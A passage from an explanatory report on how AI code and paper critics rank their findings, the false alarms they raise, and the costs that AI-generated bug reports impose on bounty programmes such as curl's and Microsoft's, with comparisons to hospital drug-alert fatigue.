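The assumption of independence fails in several ways. Two comments may describe the same flaw, so checking one makes it pointless to check the other. Two flaws may do far more damage together than separately, for example if one lets an attacker place a link and the other lets that link lead outside the safe directory. The critic should then rank the pair as one finding with a large L. Several findings may also depend on the same fact. Suppose five findings each have p at 0.5 and L at 10 hours, and all five are real only if strangers can supply the input. If one ten-minute check settles that question, it saves 25 hours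 on average. A critic that treated the findings separately would credit the check with only 5 hours.

L also has to be an amount of loss, which severity scores usually are not. Suppose one finding has a CVSS score of 9.0 and a p of 0.3, and another has a score of 4.0 and a p of 0.9. Multiplying score by p gives 2.7 and 3.6, so the second finding ranks higher. But if the company typically loses 1,000 hours to a flaw like the first and 10 hours to one like the second, the expected savings are 300 hours and 9 hours, and the first should rank higher. A critic that multiplies probabilities by raw CVSS scores can therefore rank a serious flaw too low even when both inputs are accurate.

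Sometimes the order matters less than how precisely a finding points to the problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on US food assistance payments before they go out. One approach ranks cases by their statistical risk of error, and staff then search each case for mistakes. The other adds a hypothetical AI system that flags specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that a flag takes five minutes to check, that 80% of flags are right and that staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. On average, then, a flag leads to a correction 64% of the time, or 0.128 corrections per minute. Searching one part of an unflagged case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time if there is an error to find, or at most 0.05 successful searches per minute.

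Under these assumptions, ranking by risk alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags. Checking every flag before searching unflagged cases also works better than going strictly by risk, as the p × L / c rule would suggest. The order of the flags hardly matters. When Chohlas-Wood randomized it, the conclusions were largely the same. One likely reason is that every flag takes the same time to check and is about equally likely to be right, so the flags differ mainly in the money at stake. Ordering helps most when findings vary as widely as A, B and C do.

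### How to score an order

Researchers need a numerical score to measure how well a critic orders flaws. Search engine researchers have long used one called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives credit for each useful result, gives less credit to results further down the page, and divides the total by what the best possible order would score.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a comparison of human and AI reviews of scientific papers, adapt this measure to flaws. They call it the Critique Prioritization Score, or CPS:

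- CPS = the sum of w / log₂(r + 1) over the real flaws in a review
- Normalized score = CPS / CPS of the ideal order

Here w is 2 for a Critical flaw and 1 for a Minor one, and r is the flaw's position in the review. The ideal order puts all the Critical flaws first. Phan and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a review that raises four flaws in a paper on neural networks.

| Position | Flaw | Severity | Credit |
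|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconsistent notation | Minor | 1 / 1 = 1.000 |
| 2 | No comparison with an established method | Critical | 2 / 1.585 = 1.262 |
| 3 | Unlabelled axes in a figure | Minor | 1 / 2 = 0.500 |
| 4 | A gap in a proof | Critical | 2 / 2.322 = 0.861 |

The credits add up to 3.623. The ideal order would earn 4.193, so the normalized score is 3.623 / 4.193, or 0.864.

A review that opens with notation and ends with a broken proof can score that high because even the worst possible order, with both Minor flaws first, earns 3.492 and scores 0.83. Scores for these four flaws can therefore only range from 0.83 to 1, and a random order averages 0.92. Longer lists have the same problem. If a review raises nine Minor flaws and puts its only Critical flaw tenth, it scores 0.87, while a random order of those ten flaws averages 0.90.

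The scores stay high partly because credit falls slowly with rank. A flaw in tenth place gets 29% of the credit it would get in first place. The weights also make a Critical flaw worth only two Minor ones. If the Critical flaw counted for 100, like the security hole in the earlier recall example, the review that lists it tenth would score 0.32 instead of 0.87.

A review can also get a perfect score of 1 without ordering anything. This happens when it contains only Minor flaws, because every order is then ideal, or when it contains a single real flaw. The score doesn't penalise omissions, so the reviewer in the example could raise it from 0.864 to 1 by deleting both Critical flaws.

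NDCG scores tend to cluster near the maximum of 1. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, proved that with the usual logarithmic discount, the score of any ranking method approaches 1 as the number of items grows. They also proved that, given enough items, the better of two substantially different methods will almost always score higher, even if the gap is tiny. Small differences can therefore be meaningful when a search engine ranks a million pages, but the proof gives no such assurance for a peer review with only ten flaws.

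Rating flaws on more levels of severity might make it easier to judge how well a critic orders them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compares 14 systems that reorder search results and counts the queries on which NDCG fails to separate them well, because all of them score 1, all score 0 or at least half of the pairs tie. This happened on 46% of queries in one collection and 31% in another, but on only 6% to 7% in a collection where people had graded the relevance of each result. The collections differ in other ways too, so the grading may not explain the whole gap, but two levels allow only a coarse judgment of an order.

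A simpler method is to count only the flaws listed near the top. In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents inspect the code behind machine-learning papers and list problems that could stop others from reproducing the results. The agents ranked the problems by how likely users were to encounter them, and only the first ten counted. On papers from one 2026 conference, the best agent's first ten covered 25% of the problems users had reported, or 58% including looser matches.

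Scoring only the first few findings reflects a reader's limited time better than gradually reducing the credit for findings lower in the list. With a limit of five, a critical flaw in tenth place adds nothing to the critic's score. But the order of the first five then has no effect on the score, and a finding that takes five minutes to check counts the same as one that takes an hour.

Researchers could set the limit in minutes instead and measure how much of the possible saving an order achieves. In the 60-minute example, the best possible saving is 41.7 hours. Ordering by confidence achieves 23% of it and ordering by severity 72%, so this measure separates the orders clearly. But it is harder to apply, because someone has to estimate the loss and checking time for every finding.

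### Human and AI reviews of 600 papers

Phan and colleagues applied their score to 600 papers, 200 each from the machine-learning conferences ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. They compared the human reviews with reviews by five AI systems. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, extracted the flaws from every review, checked them against the paper and merged duplicates to form one pool. Its instructions were to label a flaw Critical if fixing it required new experiments, revised proofs or changes to the main claims, and Minor if editing the text was enough. Recall is the share of this pool that a reviewer found, so flaws that everybody missed don't count.

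| Reviewer | Recall of Critical flaws | Recall of Minor flaws | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31% | 25% | 0.975 |
| CycleReviewer | 22% | 18% | 0.969 |
| DeepReview | 35% | 23% | 0.967 |
| Reviewer2 | 64% | 47% | 0.972 |
| SEA | 20% | 21% | 0.984 |
| TreeReview | 25% | 32% | 0.977 |

Reviewer2 found about twice as many of the Critical flaws as the human reviews did, and about 4% of the flaws it raised were false, compared with 16% for CycleReviewer. Both percentages are probably too low because the judge tended not to reject vague criticisms. TreeReview found more Minor flaws than the human reviews but fewer Critical ones. About 26% of its arguments were about clarity and presentation, compared with 9% in the human reviews.

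The ordering scores are almost identical. An editor who relied on them would choose SEA, which has the highest score but missed four out of five Critical flaws, more than any other reviewer.

Phan and colleagues draw no conclusion about which reviewer orders flaws best, and their checks support this caution. When they reran the same prompts on 30 papers, the new ranking of reviewers by ordering score correlated with the old one at only 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Changing the judge also changed the scores. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge on 150 papers, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.90.

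Reviews that listed at least one real flaw still scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so those lower scores don't mean that the reviews were badly ordered. A review scores 0 if none of the flaws it lists are real, and the judges disagreed about which flaws were real. If CycleReviewer's reviews with at least one real flaw also scored in that range, its average of 0.78 implies that GPT-5.6-Sol judged none of the listed flaws to be real in about one in five of CycleReviewer's reviews.

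Average scores near 0.97 could arise even if neither people nor models put serious flaws first. Random ordering would score only about 0.90 on a list of ten flaws with one Critical flaw. But reviews whose flaws all have the same severity score 1 in any order. If 70% of the reviews were like this and the other 30% were in random order, the average would still be about 0.97. All the flaws were Minor in the reviews of one ICML paper, for which the human reviewers and Reviewer2 raised 20 real flaws between them.

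The mix of flaws may also explain why human reviews of accepted papers scored slightly higher for ordering than reviews of rejected papers. The difference was 0.006, which was statistically significant. Accepted papers may have fewer Critical flaws to put in the wrong place. Alternatively, reviewers may organise their comments better when they like a paper.

Even if the reviewers put Critical flaws first, they may not be judging how serious each flaw is. Phan and colleagues describe raising major flaws first as an academic norm. A model could follow that norm by copying the usual layout of a review, with objections to the method near the top and typos at the end. This would work for most papers but fail when the serious problem looks like a typo, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose.

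The severity labels are uncertain too. Twenty experienced researchers labelled flaws from 30 of the papers, and their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.347. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If Critical and Minor flaws were equally common, this kappa would mean that the researchers and the judge chose the same label about two-thirds of the time. The paper also reports 100% agreement to within one level, which is guaranteed on a two-level scale. Experts in software security often disagree about severity as well, so the judge may not be the only source of the disagreement.

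Phan and colleagues found that many of these disagreements were borderline cases. When they replaced the judge's labels with the experts', only reviewers that were already statistically tied changed places, so the large differences in recall look fairly reliable. The ordering score will remain weak evidence about ranking until its labels are more dependable and its scale is wider. Giving every reviewer the same list of confirmed flaws to order would also help, because differences in what they found could not affect the result.

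## Whether long lists of flaws hide the serious ones

Researchers have mostly studied how critics' reviews change as they get longer, because counting the bugs in a review is easier than observing how people use it. Much of the evidence about readers comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, the critic that commented on the file-access function, dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. It is still relevant here because McAleese and colleagues varied how much it wrote and measured the effects.

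McAleese and colleagues trained their critic in much the same way as ChatGPT, starting from the same GPT-4 model. The main difficulty was getting good ratings. Someone comparing two reviews of an unfamiliar program often doesn't know what is wrong with it, so they can't tell which review missed the worst bug. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert bugs, a step they call "tampering".

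A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written and added a subtle bug. In one example, a function creates several separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it so that it creates one list and refers to it several times. The output looks the same until someone edits one of the lists and all the others change with it. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. (McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this check strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.)

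The same contractor compared four reviews of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They scored each review from 1 to 7 on the features described earlier, including its overall quality. The ratings were more consistent when contractors had a known bug to look for. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two reviews was better. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect inconsistent ratings were the reason.

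McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic through reinforcement learning.

The last step is a search that runs each time someone uses the critic. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage that it quotes from the program, called a highlight. The search makes the model begin a new highlight, generates four continuations and keeps the two with the best reward scores. After four rounds it has 28 candidate reviews, and it picks the one with the highest total:

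- Total = reward model score + bonus × number of highlights

As an invented example, suppose a review with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five highlights has a score of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.05 per highlight, the short review scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. With a bonus of 0.2, the long one scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. Changing the bonus therefore makes the critic's reviews longer or shorter without retraining. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced between two and five highlights on average.

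The bonus is the same for a security hole as for a vague function name. Only the reward score can differ between the two, and it reflects the ratings of contractors who were told to favour accurate, complete and concise reviews without nitpicks.

### What CriticGPT gained and lost by saying more

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's answers that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors preferred its reviews to other contractors' reviews in 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports that CriticGPT's reviews were preferred to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons, and attributes that preference partly to CriticGPT producing fewer nitpicks and invented bugs.

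Contractors preferred CriticGPT to human reviewers more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know a particular library. But the inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, so the result on natural bugs is a better guide to ordinary use.

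Longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and false findings. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but both had much higher rates of nitpicks and false findings than human reviewers.

Even a short list can hide a serious flaw. In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues show more of CriticGPT's comments on the file-access function. Besides identifying the real security hole, CriticGPT objected that the function opens files only for reading, which it said "could create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", and that printing error messages might expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated these problems. All three comments sound like security warnings, and a reader who doesn't know Python well has little reason to start with the serious one.

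People were fairly good at removing such comments. Contractors who were given CriticGPT's review as an editable draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. On natural bugs, these human-model teams wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. At a given level of completeness, they also made fewer spurious claims than the model did at any setting of the bonus. But these contractors had only a few comments on a short program to check, so the result doesn't show that they could filter a list of fifty. OpenAI also reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs.

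McAleese and colleagues did not know which critic setting would help overseers most. Testing this would have meant collecting human ratings with the critic at each setting, training a separate chat model on each set of ratings and comparing the results, which was too expensive. They instead assumed that helping people catch more bugs would lead to better training data. They note that this could fail if a critic consistently biases raters.

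### False alarms on work with nothing wrong

A critic that always complains can look very good if every program in a test contains a bug. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, avoid this by pairing flawed work with clean work. A backtest checks how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. A flawed backtest can make a worthless strategy look profitable, for example by using tomorrow's price to decide today's trade.

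Ulesov and colleagues used 48 flawed backtests covering eight types of flaw. Each has a clean twin with the same strategy, dates and coding style but one difference in method. They presented every backtest both as code and as a prose description, and tried three sets of instructions. The first set, the open instructions, didn't list possible flaws. The second listed the eight types, and the third added a warning that clean backtests were common. The table shows the results for their main model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

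| Instructions | Flaws found in code (of 48) | False alarms on clean code (of 48) | Flaws found in prose (of 48) | False alarms on clean prose (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 35 | 45 | 39 | 18 |
| List of flaw types | 48 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| List and warning | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |

With open instructions, the model flagged 93.8% of the clean code as flawed. Across models and instructions, many of the false alarms were about safeguards. One was that the trading costs were unrealistic, and it cited the line that set a realistic cost.

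The list of flaw types cut false alarms on code from 45 to 10 and raised the number of flaws found. The warning then removed the remaining false alarms without losing any flaws. A list like this may be less useful outside the test, where work can contain a flaw that fits none of the eight types.

The warning was also true, since half the backtests were clean. It may have led the model to report flaws only on stronger evidence. The planted flaws were clear enough to meet that standard, but subtler ones might not be. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had the same list and warning, also raised no false alarms on code, but it missed 6 of the 48 flaws.

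False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100 submissions are flawed and that the model performs as it did on code. With open instructions, it would find about 7 of the flawed ones and raise 84 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in 13 would be real. With the list, it would find all 10 and raise about 19 false alarms. The test is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 7% even after the warning, and at that rate about four in ten alarms would be false.

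The warning did not work for every model. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, found all 48 flaws in the code but still reported flaws in 38 of the 48 clean items. Three of the four models tested had perfect recall under these instructions, so recall alone would not have distinguished them, but their false alarm rates on clean code were 0%, 17% and 79%.

The job title in the instructions also affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Flash raised no false alarms on the clean code as an "auditor", five as a "skeptical reviewer", and six as a "risk manager". As a "risk manager", it also missed two real flaws. Asking a critic to be tough may therefore produce more complaints without finding more real flaws.

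Overseers could not have solved the problem by reading only the findings the model was sure of. On clean items, the model was wrong 35% of the time when it gave a confidence above 0.85. This undermines any ranking that multiplies severity by the critic's stated confidence, because a confident false alarm about a severe flaw would stay near the top.

### Why two versions of CR-Bench disagree

In the backtest audit, the critic either raises an alarm about a whole submission or doesn't, whereas code reviewers usually write several comments on each change. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether reviewers that look harder for bugs also write more comments that are useless. Their updated version, *CR-Bench-v2*, appeared in November and reached the opposite conclusion.

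Both versions use 174 code changes with one known bug each. They measure detection (the share of known bugs that at least one comment identifies) and usefulness (the share of comments that a judge model rates as valid, whether or not they mention the known bug). Both also compare a single pass over the code with the two-pass method described earlier.

The November version uses three judge models, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the only judge in March. The table shows its scores.

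| Version | Model | Detection, one pass | Detection, two passes | Usefulness, one pass | Usefulness, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 84% | 66% |
| March | GPT-5-mini | 18% | 28% | 74% | 48% |
| November | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 32% | 82% | 90% |
| November | GPT-5-mini | 21% | 28% | 75% | 79% |

In March, Pereira and colleagues found that a second pass caught more bugs but made the comments much less useful, and they concluded that reviewers face a trade-off. In November, they found that a second pass caught more bugs and made the comments more useful for all four models they tested.

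One change was in the judge's instructions. In March, the judge had to label a comment as noise if it was incorrect, irrelevant or not actionable. The November instructions add that it should use this label only for comments that "really feel annoying or not helpful" and call the rest valid. This makes it easier for a comment to count as useful, but it probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because a more lenient judge should also have raised the scores for single-pass reviews, which barely moved.

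The reviews had probably changed too. The March scores imply that two-pass GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,100 comments, if each known bug counted once. In November it wrote about 1,600. The November second-pass prompt also includes an instruction not to repeat issues already raised, which is missing from the March listing. Because several things changed at once, comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which change mattered. But at least by this measure, a second pass doesn't have to fill a review with noise.

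The usefulness ratings are shaky. The three judges rated 96%, 75% and 37% of the same single-pass comments by GPT-5-mini as useful. They agreed that a second pass helped, but not on how many comments were useful. When three developers labelled 60 comments, each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them.

Usefulness, like precision, does not measure how important a comment is. The judges rated an average of 78% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful, but it detected only 8% of the known bugs. A developer who read its comments would mostly find reasonable advice and still miss the main problem.

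The stronger models detected serious bugs more often than less serious ones. With two passes, GPT-5.2 detected 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models were more likely to miss defects that were complex or did not stand out. But GPT-5.2 still missed more than half of the high-severity bugs, and ranking can't surface bugs that a model didn't detect.

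### Whether finding more must mean more false findings

A critic's recall and precision trade off against each other when only its confidence threshold for reporting a flaw changes. Suppose a critic ranks ten possible flaws by confidence, and the four real ones are in places 1, 2, 4 and 7.

| Number reported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 | 100% | 50% |
| First 4 | 75% | 75% |
| First 7 | 57% | 100% |

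Reporting more findings raises recall here and lowers precision. But a critic that ranked the four real findings first could report only those and score 100% on both. The better a critic can tell real flaws from false ones, the less precision it loses as it reports more.

The experiments are consistent with this. Varying CriticGPT's bonus traded precision against recall, but training improved both. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, without its search step, had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. It was also more precise than the production version of ChatGPT, which had far more training, but could be less complete. In the backtest audit, the list of flaw types also raised recall while reducing false alarms.

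Code review tools show the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues tested a tool called Hybrid-Review with three different models. The versions averaged 4.6, 6.6 and 8.0 comments per code change and found 11%, 20% and 28% of the problems, respectively, so for this tool longer lists went with finding more. But another tool, PR-Review, averaged only 1.5 comments per change and found 24% of the problems, more than Hybrid-Review's average of 20%. Its precision was 15%, compared with 3% for Hybrid-Review. Both precision figures may be too low, because a comment counted as false if it matched nothing that human reviewers had raised. Hybrid-Review adds reports from conventional bug-finding programs to the model's input, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that these reports do not help unless someone processes them carefully.

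A developer can therefore sometimes shorten the list and find more flaws by improving the critic. With any given critic, there is still a trade-off between keeping the list short and finding more flaws, and the best balance depends on what readers do with the extra comments.

### What readers do with long lists

McAleese and colleagues came close to testing this. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming contest problems. In each pair, one solution passed the official tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Comments from an early critic did not significantly change how often they chose correctly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not find the bugs, since they had generated many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart. The experiment therefore shows that a weak critic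 doesn't help, but it doesn't show whether a long list hides a good comment.

Another check used answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, a second rater read the answer with CriticGPT's comment, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without a critic rated 6% of flawless answers that low. The comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had complained about. McAleese and colleagues also found that checking the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores turned up more real problems and fewer invented ones. The reward model was not trained specifically to judge severity, but its scores could still help people decide what to read first.

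A better test would give readers the same program with the same serious bug and vary the number of minor comments around it. The experiments described so far did not do this. Pereira and colleagues mention complaints about noisy comments, but these come from engineers' feedback, not from measurements of what engineers read.

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks it against the patient's other drugs and may display an alert. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling the order or override it, and hospitals have records of these responses. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two sites. One site tiered its alerts, meaning it presented them differently depending on their severity, and the other did not.

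Their best-known result is that doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered site but only 34% at the other. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* repeats these figures as evidence for tiering. But *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide with the same figures, adds that the tiered site used a "hard stop" for these alerts, so doctors could not override them. Acceptance was therefore bound to be 100%, and the figure doesn't measure attention.

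The next level of severity gives a fairer comparison. Doctors overrode most of these alerts at both sites, but they accepted 29% at the tiered site and 11% at the other. The slide suggests that the tiered site caused less "alert fatigue", the tendency to stop paying attention after too many warnings, because it interrupted doctors less often. That is plausible, but the sites may also have differed in staff, patients or software.

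A newer study from Shanghai, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar problem. It analysed 123,914 prescriptions that a hospital's software had flagged. The share that doctors did not go ahead with was 1% for reminders, 54% for warnings and 97% for mandatory alerts. Doctors could ignore a reminder, but a warning required them to change the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory alert blocked the prescription until they changed it. The differences may therefore reflect the extra work more than any judgement about importance.

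A code reviewer could copy the hard stop by blocking a merge until someone deals with the flaw. In November, Pereira and colleagues advised against this because even the best reviewers they tested missed about two-thirds of the known bugs. Each false finding would also hold up good code.

A Baltimore hospital tested the simplest remedy, which is to shorten the list. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers the five months before and after Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. The researchers looked at orders that triggered only one alert, so they could tell which alert doctors were responding to. Interaction alerts on these orders fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%.

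The near doubling of the acceptance rate may not mean that doctors paid more attention. They accepted 398 interaction alerts before the change and 175 afterwards. Suppose they had always accepted about 175 of the severe ones. They would then have accepted 223 of the roughly 14,800 intermediate alerts, or 1.5%, and removing the intermediate alerts would raise the average to 3.9% without any doctor reading more carefully. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, as they could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. The shorter list may also have let through some harm that those 223 accepted alerts could have prevented.

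Doctors did not start accepting more of the other warnings, which would have been expected if long lists had been hiding them. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21% to 18%. But the list was still long, with about 16% of all drug orders triggering an alert, compared with 26% before. Most of the single alerts concerned duplicates, which appeared even for drugs that doctors routinely reorder. Alerts that appeared together used the same font and colour. Earlier research described in the study had mixed results, including two studies in which reducing the number of alerts did not change the share that doctors accepted.

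Severity labels alone do not seem to get much attention either. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". Many of them may have been right to do so, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended something different in only 3% of cases. A single combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for half of the alerts. Doctors who had seen the same warning many times, usually without needing to act, had good reason to expect the next one to be no different.

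A doctor may override an alert and still act on it. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). Some may have picked a reason just to close the window, but others probably read the alert and followed its advice. Counting how often developers change their code after an AI comment would have the same weakness, because a developer might check the problem and correctly decide to leave the code as it is.

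Tiering can help only if the alerts are in the right tiers. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical center where an expert panel reviewed the 201 most frequent alerts and lowered the severity of 99. Doctors had therefore been seeing exaggerated ratings on about half of these alerts. An AI critic that overstates minor problems, as CriticGPT did with the file-access function, would fill its top tier with them in the same way.

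## What it costs to check reports in bug bounty programmes

A doctor can dismiss a drug alert in seconds, but finding out whether a reported security flaw exists can take hours. Bug bounty programmes get many reports of such flaws from strangers, who increasingly use AI to find and describe them. The programmes therefore have some of the best figures on how much work it takes to check a critic's findings.

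### Who pays for each step

A bounty has five steps. The programme belongs either to a company or to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

| Step | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A researcher looks for a flaw and writes a report | The researcher, who earns nothing if the programme rejects it |
| Reproduction | Staff try to make the flaw occur and decide whether it threatens security | The programme, or a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that it pays to do this |
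| Severity rating | Staff decide how serious the flaw is, often after discussion with the researcher | Mainly the programme |
| Payment | The researcher receives a reward, usually a larger one for a more severe flaw | The programme |
| Fix | Developers write, test and release a repair | The developers, then every user who has to install it |

curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, has billions of installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that a team of seven received three or four reports a week. Assessing one took hours to several days and usually involved more than one member. The team rejected most reports. For the valid ones, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to make sure they had understood the flaw. According to The Stack, curl's bounty paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed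 flaws, or roughly $1,150 per flaw.

AI has made bug reports much easier to produce, because a model can search a program and write a convincing report with little human help. The person who checks the report can't just trust its evidence, because the reporter may have a reason to exaggerate and a wrong decision can leave users exposed. The checker also has to know how people use the software, which often determines whether a bug is a security problem.

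The talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security vendor. An AI scan of a company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each took $128,000 of engineers' time. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check, a ratio of 400 to 1. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the checking, and can decide to scan less. In a bounty programme, the researcher would pay the $315 and the programme would pay the $128,000.

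AI can make reports worth submitting even when they are unlikely to be right. A researcher who cares only about money will submit a report if the reward multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds the cost of preparing the report. If the reward is $1,000 and the report takes $200 worth of work, the researcher breaks even at a 20% chance of success. If AI reduces the cost to $1, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%, and the programme might check 999 false reports for every real flaw. Most researchers also care about their reputation, but a few who don't can submit enough reports to fill a queue.

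### Microsoft's queue

Microsoft receives reports, checks them, pays for them and repairs the flaws, so it can see how much time and money the whole process takes. Ellis cites figures on Microsoft's queue from a 2026 conference talk by Joe Miller. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to confirm that a reported issue didn't exist. The share of submissions with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%.

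At a rate of 24%, about 2,400 of the 10,000 monthly submissions lead to no fix. If each takes at least an hour, Microsoft spends at least 2,400 engineer-hours a month on them, the full-time work of about 15 people. This estimate excludes the other 7,600 submissions, which engineers also have to reproduce and rate before anyone can fix the flaws.

A smaller share of submissions now contain nothing to fix, but checking them takes more time in total. Before the tenfold rise, Microsoft would have received about 1,000 submissions a month. Even if 42% of those had contained nothing to fix, checking that 42% would have taken about 420 hours. To get back to 420 hours at the current volume, Microsoft would need to reduce the share with nothing to fix to about 4%.

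The hour is also an average of very different cases. Ellis notes that obvious junk is quick to close and that reports that look real take up most of the time. Suppose 80 of 100 false reports are junk that takes three minutes each, and the other 20 are plausible and take an hour each. The junk takes 4 hours and the plausible reports take 20, so a filter that caught all the junk would remove 80% of the false reports but save only a sixth of the time.

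Elastic, a software company that used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, found that its analysts spent most of their time on reports they closed as informative or not applicable.

Invented reports have nearly disappeared at curl. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to the spring and describes recent reports as typically accurate but far too long. Researchers had used AI in all of the hundreds of reports that curl received over the previous few months. Stenberg lists "hours to days" for assessing each report and says better ones take longer. A more precise critic can therefore take more of its overseer's time per finding, because the overseer can no longer reject most findings at a glance.

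### How programmes responded in 2026

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January. Its notice, which TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes, blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. The project also left HackerOne for GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but *curl security moves again* (2026) calls that part of the decision a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne in March without the rewards.

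Reports kept arriving after curl stopped paying rewards. In October, Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that curl had received about 10 a day over a weekend and the days that followed. In 2025, it received three or four a week. Invented reports became rare after the rewards stopped, but AI models also improved over the same months, so it is hard to know how much the policy change contributed.

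Since 26 October, the project has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where outsiders can help to assess and fix them. Only high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. He accepts that risk because the team is close to its limit. Over 90% of submissions in recent years quickly turned out to be below high severity, so a rough judgement of severity is enough to decide where to report most of them.

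In March, Google began to require stronger proof for bug reports on some classes of open-source project and stopped paying for ordinary product vulnerabilities in others, according to *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát*, an article on the Hungarian technology site HWSW. Acceptable proof included a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or a fix that the project had already adopted, according to Google's announcement as quoted in a news story reposted on longform.social. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme until early 2027. HWSW attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid.

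Apple limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once and added waiting periods, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited by Leong (2026) in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*.

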